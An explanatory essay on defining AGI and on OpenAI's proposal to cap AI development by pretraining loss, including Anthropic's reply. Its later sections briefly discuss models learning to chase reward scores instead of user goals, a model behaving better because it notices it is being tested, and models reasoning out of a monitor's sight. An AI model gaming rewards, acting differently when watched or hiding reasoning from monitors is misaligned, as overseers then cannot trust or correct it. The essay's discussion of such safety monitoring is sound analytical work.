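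ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, each at six reasoning levels. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, only the notes Astra wrote carried over from one request to the next. With the other, its hidden reasoning also carried over, and software compressed the conversation when it grew long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between requests |
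|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published figures therefore come from different effort settings. At maximum effort the figures are 62.7% and 98.6%, a gap nearly as wide. When Astra kept its reasoning, extra effort made little difference, and it used about half as much text on games it solved under both setups. This suggests that with the standard harness Astra spent much of its effort working out again what it had already understood.

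The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* uses the gap to dismiss the higher score. The harness clearly matters, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July that the same two changes greatly helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the harness doesn't contain the solutions to the games, and Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness was already an enormous improvement over the 0.43% reported for GPT-5.5 in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

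Neither figure measures the model alone, because a model needs software, called a harness, to show it the screen and carry out its moves. A common harness is best for comparing companies, but there is a good case for letting Astra keep its reasoning when comparing it with people, since the human players could remember their thoughts between moves. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. When Astra kept its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

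The same disagreement arises over memory in general. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers use long conversations and search tools to hide a model's inability to store new memories, and call these workarounds "capability contortions". Brockman considers it a detail whether a system remembers by changing its network or by using a notepad, as long as it learns and adapts. A person with severe amnesia who keeps an excellent notebook can manage many jobs, which might satisfy an employer, but a neurologist would still diagnose amnesia. So whether Astra can remember last week's instructions depends partly on whether "Astra" refers to the trained network or to the product OpenAI sells.

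ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, which follows Chollet's definition of intelligence. It did not claim that Astra had this ability. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

### Already here, not yet here, or meaningless

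Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, the textbook author, argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived. According to Musser's article, they reasoned that the first large language models were general, though not very good, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The models could do things nobody had trained them for, because predicting the next word in any text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues also argued that AI had already reached human-level general intelligence.

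This reading of "general" is fair, and it agrees with DeepMind's classification of ChatGPT as an emerging AGI, but it still needs to include a minimum level of performance. ELIZA, the 1966 chatbot, would reply to a sentence on any subject, and nobody thinks that made it generally intelligent.

Goertzel doesn't think AGI has arrived. He told Musser that he could do everything he had seen Astra do, only more slowly, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is weak evidence either way, because it leaves open whether Astra can do everything Goertzel can, which would make it AGI by most definitions.

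Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet. He expects such a system to be more compact than people, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better. That may describe a future machine well, but it doesn't describe people either, so a system doesn't have to fit that description to match them.

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender object to the term "AGI" itself. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that its definitions mainly suit the finances of the companies trying to build AGI, or the beliefs of a fringe movement. They think promises of AGI divert money and attention from present social problems and help to justify limits on regulation. The $100 billion figure is a good example of a definition that suited the parties. But Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their definition partly to show how far the companies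 still had to go, so the complaint doesn't fit every definition.

Angshul Majumdar reaches a similar conclusion through mathematics. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system AGI is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies the following:

- the tasks;
- how often each one comes up;
- how to score performance;
- what resources the system may use.

He also proves that a small change in the mix of tasks can remove the property. Suppose AGI requires an average score of at least 0.90, and a system scores 0.95 on office tasks and 0 on tasks that require it to remember last week. The system passes with an average of 0.912 if office tasks make up 96% of the mix, but fails with 0.893 if they make up 94%.

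The example works because the system was close to the threshold. When every score lies between 0 and 1, moving two percentage points of the mix can change the average by at most 0.02, so a system with an average of 0.97 would still pass. Majumdar is right that a claim about AGI needs a stated set of tasks, but a claim that leaves them out can still make sense. "Tall" also depends on a comparison group, and listeners can usually tell from context whether a speaker means tall for a jockey or for a basketball player.

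### Whether the term only blurs close up

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees with people who conclude from all this that "AGI" never meant anything. He argues that a vague destination looks sharp from far away and blurs as one approaches. A city at night looks like a point of light from a plane hundreds of kilometres away. A driver arriving by road can't say at which house the city begins, but there was still a city to drive to.

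If he is right, the definitions should agree about systems far from the threshold and disagree about systems near it, and they roughly do.

| Standard | Deep Blue (1997) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Competent" on DeepMind's grid | No | No | Unsettled |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' 100% | No | No (27%) | Not scored in their paper |
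| OpenAI's charter | No | No | Not shown |
| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | No | No | No, according to Marcus |

In 1997 nobody had to choose between these standards, because every machine failed them all. Gubrud and Goertzel could use the term without an exact boundary to describe what they hoped or feared somebody would build. The argument also explains why Brockman once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. But it doesn't make the term any more useful for judging a machine that meets some of the standards and fails others. Microsoft and OpenAI needed an exact boundary because money depended on where it lay.

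Irving's picture of something that looks clear from a distance and dissolves as one approaches would also fit a mirage, so it needs evidence that something real is there, which the rising scores provide. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven of the ten human abilities and was worse in none, and Astra learned unfamiliar games that earlier models could hardly begin. These are different kinds of progress, but both bring machines closer to what people can do.

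"AGI" may still refer to more than one goal. Conversation, office work, learning from little experience and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen may be separate goals that were hard to tell apart when machines were far from all of them. If "AGI" refers to one goal with a vague boundary, machines should meet most of the definitions within a span of a few years. If machines meet some of them decades before others, people in 1997 were using one name for several different things.

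## OpenAI's proposal to measure general intelligence by text prediction

On November 22, 2026, eleven weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in a post on the company's site that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could be the basis of "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". Using this measure avoids arguments over the meaning of "AGI". He also published OpenAI's own measurements, going back to GPT-3.5. Companies normally keep such measurements secret.

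Pachocki wants to use the measure to set limits. AI companies would agree on a first level, defined by perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to go past it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would have to say in advance what counts as well enough, and his example is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

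### Loss and perplexity in numbers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns from an enormous amount of text to give every possible next token a probability. Developers test it on text it hasn't seen by checking the probability it gave to each token that actually came next.

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model gave three tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. The losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 1.03. This average is the model's pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^1.03, or 2.8, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

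If a better model assigns the same tokens probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, its loss is 0.74 and its perplexity is 2.1. Most of the improvement comes from the third token, because doubling its probability from 10% to 20% reduces the loss more than raising the second token's from 50% to 60%.

Pachocki calls these models compressors, because better predictions let text be stored in fewer bits. A token predicted with a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and one predicted with a probability of one quarter takes two. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, identifying a token takes about 16 bits for someone who knows nothing about the text, and about 11 for someone who knows only how common each token is. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 1.1 bits per token.

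Pachocki ties particular abilities to particular levels of loss. The table converts his figures on the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural ones.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
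| About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

The typical probability rises by only ten percentage points between a chatbot that could hold a conversation and a system that solved open problems in mathematics. Equal changes in perplexity therefore do not correspond to equal changes in what a model can do.

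### Why predicting text might track ability

Some tokens are easy to predict from grammar alone, but others require more. To predict what follows "34957 + 70764 =", a model has to add, unless it has seen that sum before. Working out what a program is for helps a model predict the next line. Text covers almost every subject, so a model has to acquire many abilities to keep getting better at predicting it, and researchers don't have to list those abilities in advance.

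Pachocki's evidence is mostly historical. OpenAI had tested its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year. He writes that solutions started to appear one after another when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, with AI finding simple improvements that people have missed for years.

But he matched the abilities to the levels afterwards. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog thezvi, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the axis. Pachocki says much the same, and sees this as a reason to watch the loss, since new abilities may appear that no existing test measures. At best, then, people can use loss to anticipate that new abilities will appear, but not which ones.

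Mowshowitz also asks how much of the match between loss and ability comes from everything improving over time. The same problem affects general factors in benchmark scores.

### The weaknesses Pachocki lists

Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses. One is that companies use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their figures are hard to compare. OpenAI tests on its own internal code, which is a sensible precaution because a model can't have seen that code in training, whereas it may have memorised public text. OpenAI researchers quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5* call the codebase a very good test for this reason and joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (the monorepo is the single store that holds all the code).

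Code is still a narrow kind of text for measuring general intelligence. Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. The choice of text can also change which model ranks first. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.7 on code and 2.4 on novels, and model B has 0.8 and 2.2. A predicts code better, but B predicts an equal mixture better, with a loss of 1.50 against A's 1.55. The test text determines how much each task counts, as weights do in an average and the reference machine does in Legg and Hutter's formula.

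Loss per token also depends on how a company's software cuts text into tokens. Suppose one company's software cuts a 400-byte file into 100 tokens and another's cuts it into 80. If both models predict the whole file equally well, with a total loss of 80 nats, the first has a loss of 0.8 nats per token and the second has 1.0. Dividing by bytes gives both models 0.2 nats, or about 0.29 bits, per byte. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested using bits per byte when his company became the first to follow OpenAI's example. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models' scores are directly comparable because both companies cut text into tokens in the same way, but Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test text a special case.

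Pachocki also admits that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that it doesn't measure advances made outside pretraining. For example, writing out a chain of reasoning before answering makes a model far more capable without reducing its perplexity.

The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. It must be above zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only 17%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger increases in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible loss. Lewis, who argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, compares loss to reaction time in people, which is correlated with intelligence but not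 proportional to it.

### Kaplan's reply and the reversed ranking

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki's article on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's text-prediction losses. He called the article a valuable contribution and loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to using loss as the basis for a limit.

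He compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index. The difference came from what Anthropic did after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning.

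Four OpenAI models make a harder test:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code (lower is better) | Anthropic's index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss and the index rank these four models differently, so they don't measure one quantity in different units. If they did, a model with lower loss would always have a higher index, because changing units can alter the gaps between models but not their order. Of the six pairs the models form, the two measures give the same order for three, and loss can't separate GPT-4o from o1. The orders are opposite for the other two pairs, since GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than both o1 and o3 but a lower index than either. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

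This rules out loss as a single scale for finished models. It is weaker evidence against Pachocki's main idea, since he had already said that loss doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining. A fairer test would compare models with similar training after pretraining. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come fairly close, because OpenAI trained neither to reason at length before answering. Of the two, the model with the lower loss scores higher, by 137 to 127. Pachocki would expect this result, though one pair doesn't prove much.

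The reversal also doesn't show that the index is right. According to the reference note *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, and its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's public scores. Someone who distrusts those benchmarks could argue that GPT-4.5 was more intelligent and o3 was only better trained. I doubt many people who used both for mathematics would agree, but that depends on a judgement about what should count as intelligence.

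The two measures agree much better when models are further apart. Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and an index of 169.9, Fable 5.2 had 0.237 and 179.4, and an unreleased Anthropic model from November had 0.225 and 186.3. When models are close together, the measures can rank them differently, even if they come from the same company. An unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower index (175.8 against 177.4).

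Loss and the index also imply different rates of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate with a colleague at METR that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Capability indexes show no comparable jump. In the earlier period, capability rose while loss changed little. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older and far less capable.

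On December 5 METR researchers offered a possible explanation. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes it as a hypothesis that METR has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Models differ in how well they use extra tokens of output, such as written reasoning. Loss tests one prediction at a time, so it wouldn't measure improvement in using a thousand tokens to solve a problem. That would fit the years in which the index rose and loss hardly moved. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is instead an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test text is small.

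### How a limit could go wrong

Developers normally want a low loss, but a limit would give them a reason to want a high measured loss, and Kaplan argues that they could easily get one. According to 机器之心, he lists several ways: changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding training goals other than prediction, or letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Each can raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse after reinforcement learning.

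This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so a company gives up nothing by reporting a higher one. To get a lower score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching that lie. The argument is convincing, but it applies less to losses disclosed voluntarily, such as the figures OpenAI published, because OpenAI had no limit to avoid when it collected them.

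Kaplan also worries that companies would comply honestly but shift their effort to reinforcement learning. They could train a smaller base model much more intensively afterwards, or move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. He thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of one can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what its users want.

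Kaplan supports this with automated audits of four Claude models that went through similar later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. He calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which could improve its score without improving its behaviour outside tests.

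Pachocki fears the opposite danger, for which there is also evidence. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or monitoring program to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too. Neither has shown which risk is greater.

### The case for one imperfect number

A limit needs a threshold that everyone can locate, and most alternatives to text-prediction loss are worse in some way. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum. MMLU clearly separated GPT-2 (32.4%), GPT-3 (43.9%) and GPT-4 (86.4%), according to scores reported by Understanding AI, but it barely separates their successors. Loss on a fixed text can keep falling until it approaches its minimum, whose value is unknown.

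Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so a company could stop before the stage that worries Kaplan. Loss also reflects improvements in training methods, which the compute thresholds in current laws don't account for. METR's Ajeya Cotra called it a natural measure to track and set limits around.

OpenAI's leaders want limits on how far AI may exceed people, but prediction loss doesn't indicate the human level. Testing people on token prediction wouldn't help much. In a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, people did worse at it than quite small language models, which nobody considered more intelligent than people. Without a human reference point, the measure is less human-centred than most, though it still relies on text people wrote. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to find the danger level by other means.

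OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. A successor would reach 0.70, the edge of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, in about two and a half months at METR's recent rate, or about a year and a half at the older rate. The recent rate is based on less than a year of releases, so the shorter estimate is a rough guess.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists these as capability indexes, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also wants outside auditors working inside the companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants at least as much attention given to how much of the development work AI does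 and whether monitoring is improving.

Pachocki wrote "perplexity and other measurements", so his view is closer to Kaplan's than talk of a single speed limit suggests. Using several measures doesn't require combining them into one score. Companies could agree to stop when a model crosses any one of several thresholds. If the thresholds were 0.89 for loss and 145 for the index, GPT-4.5 would cross the first, o3 would cross the second, and GPT-4o and o1 would cross neither. This rule wouldn't require anyone to decide whether GPT-4.5 or o3 was more intelligent, though someone would still have to justify the two thresholds.
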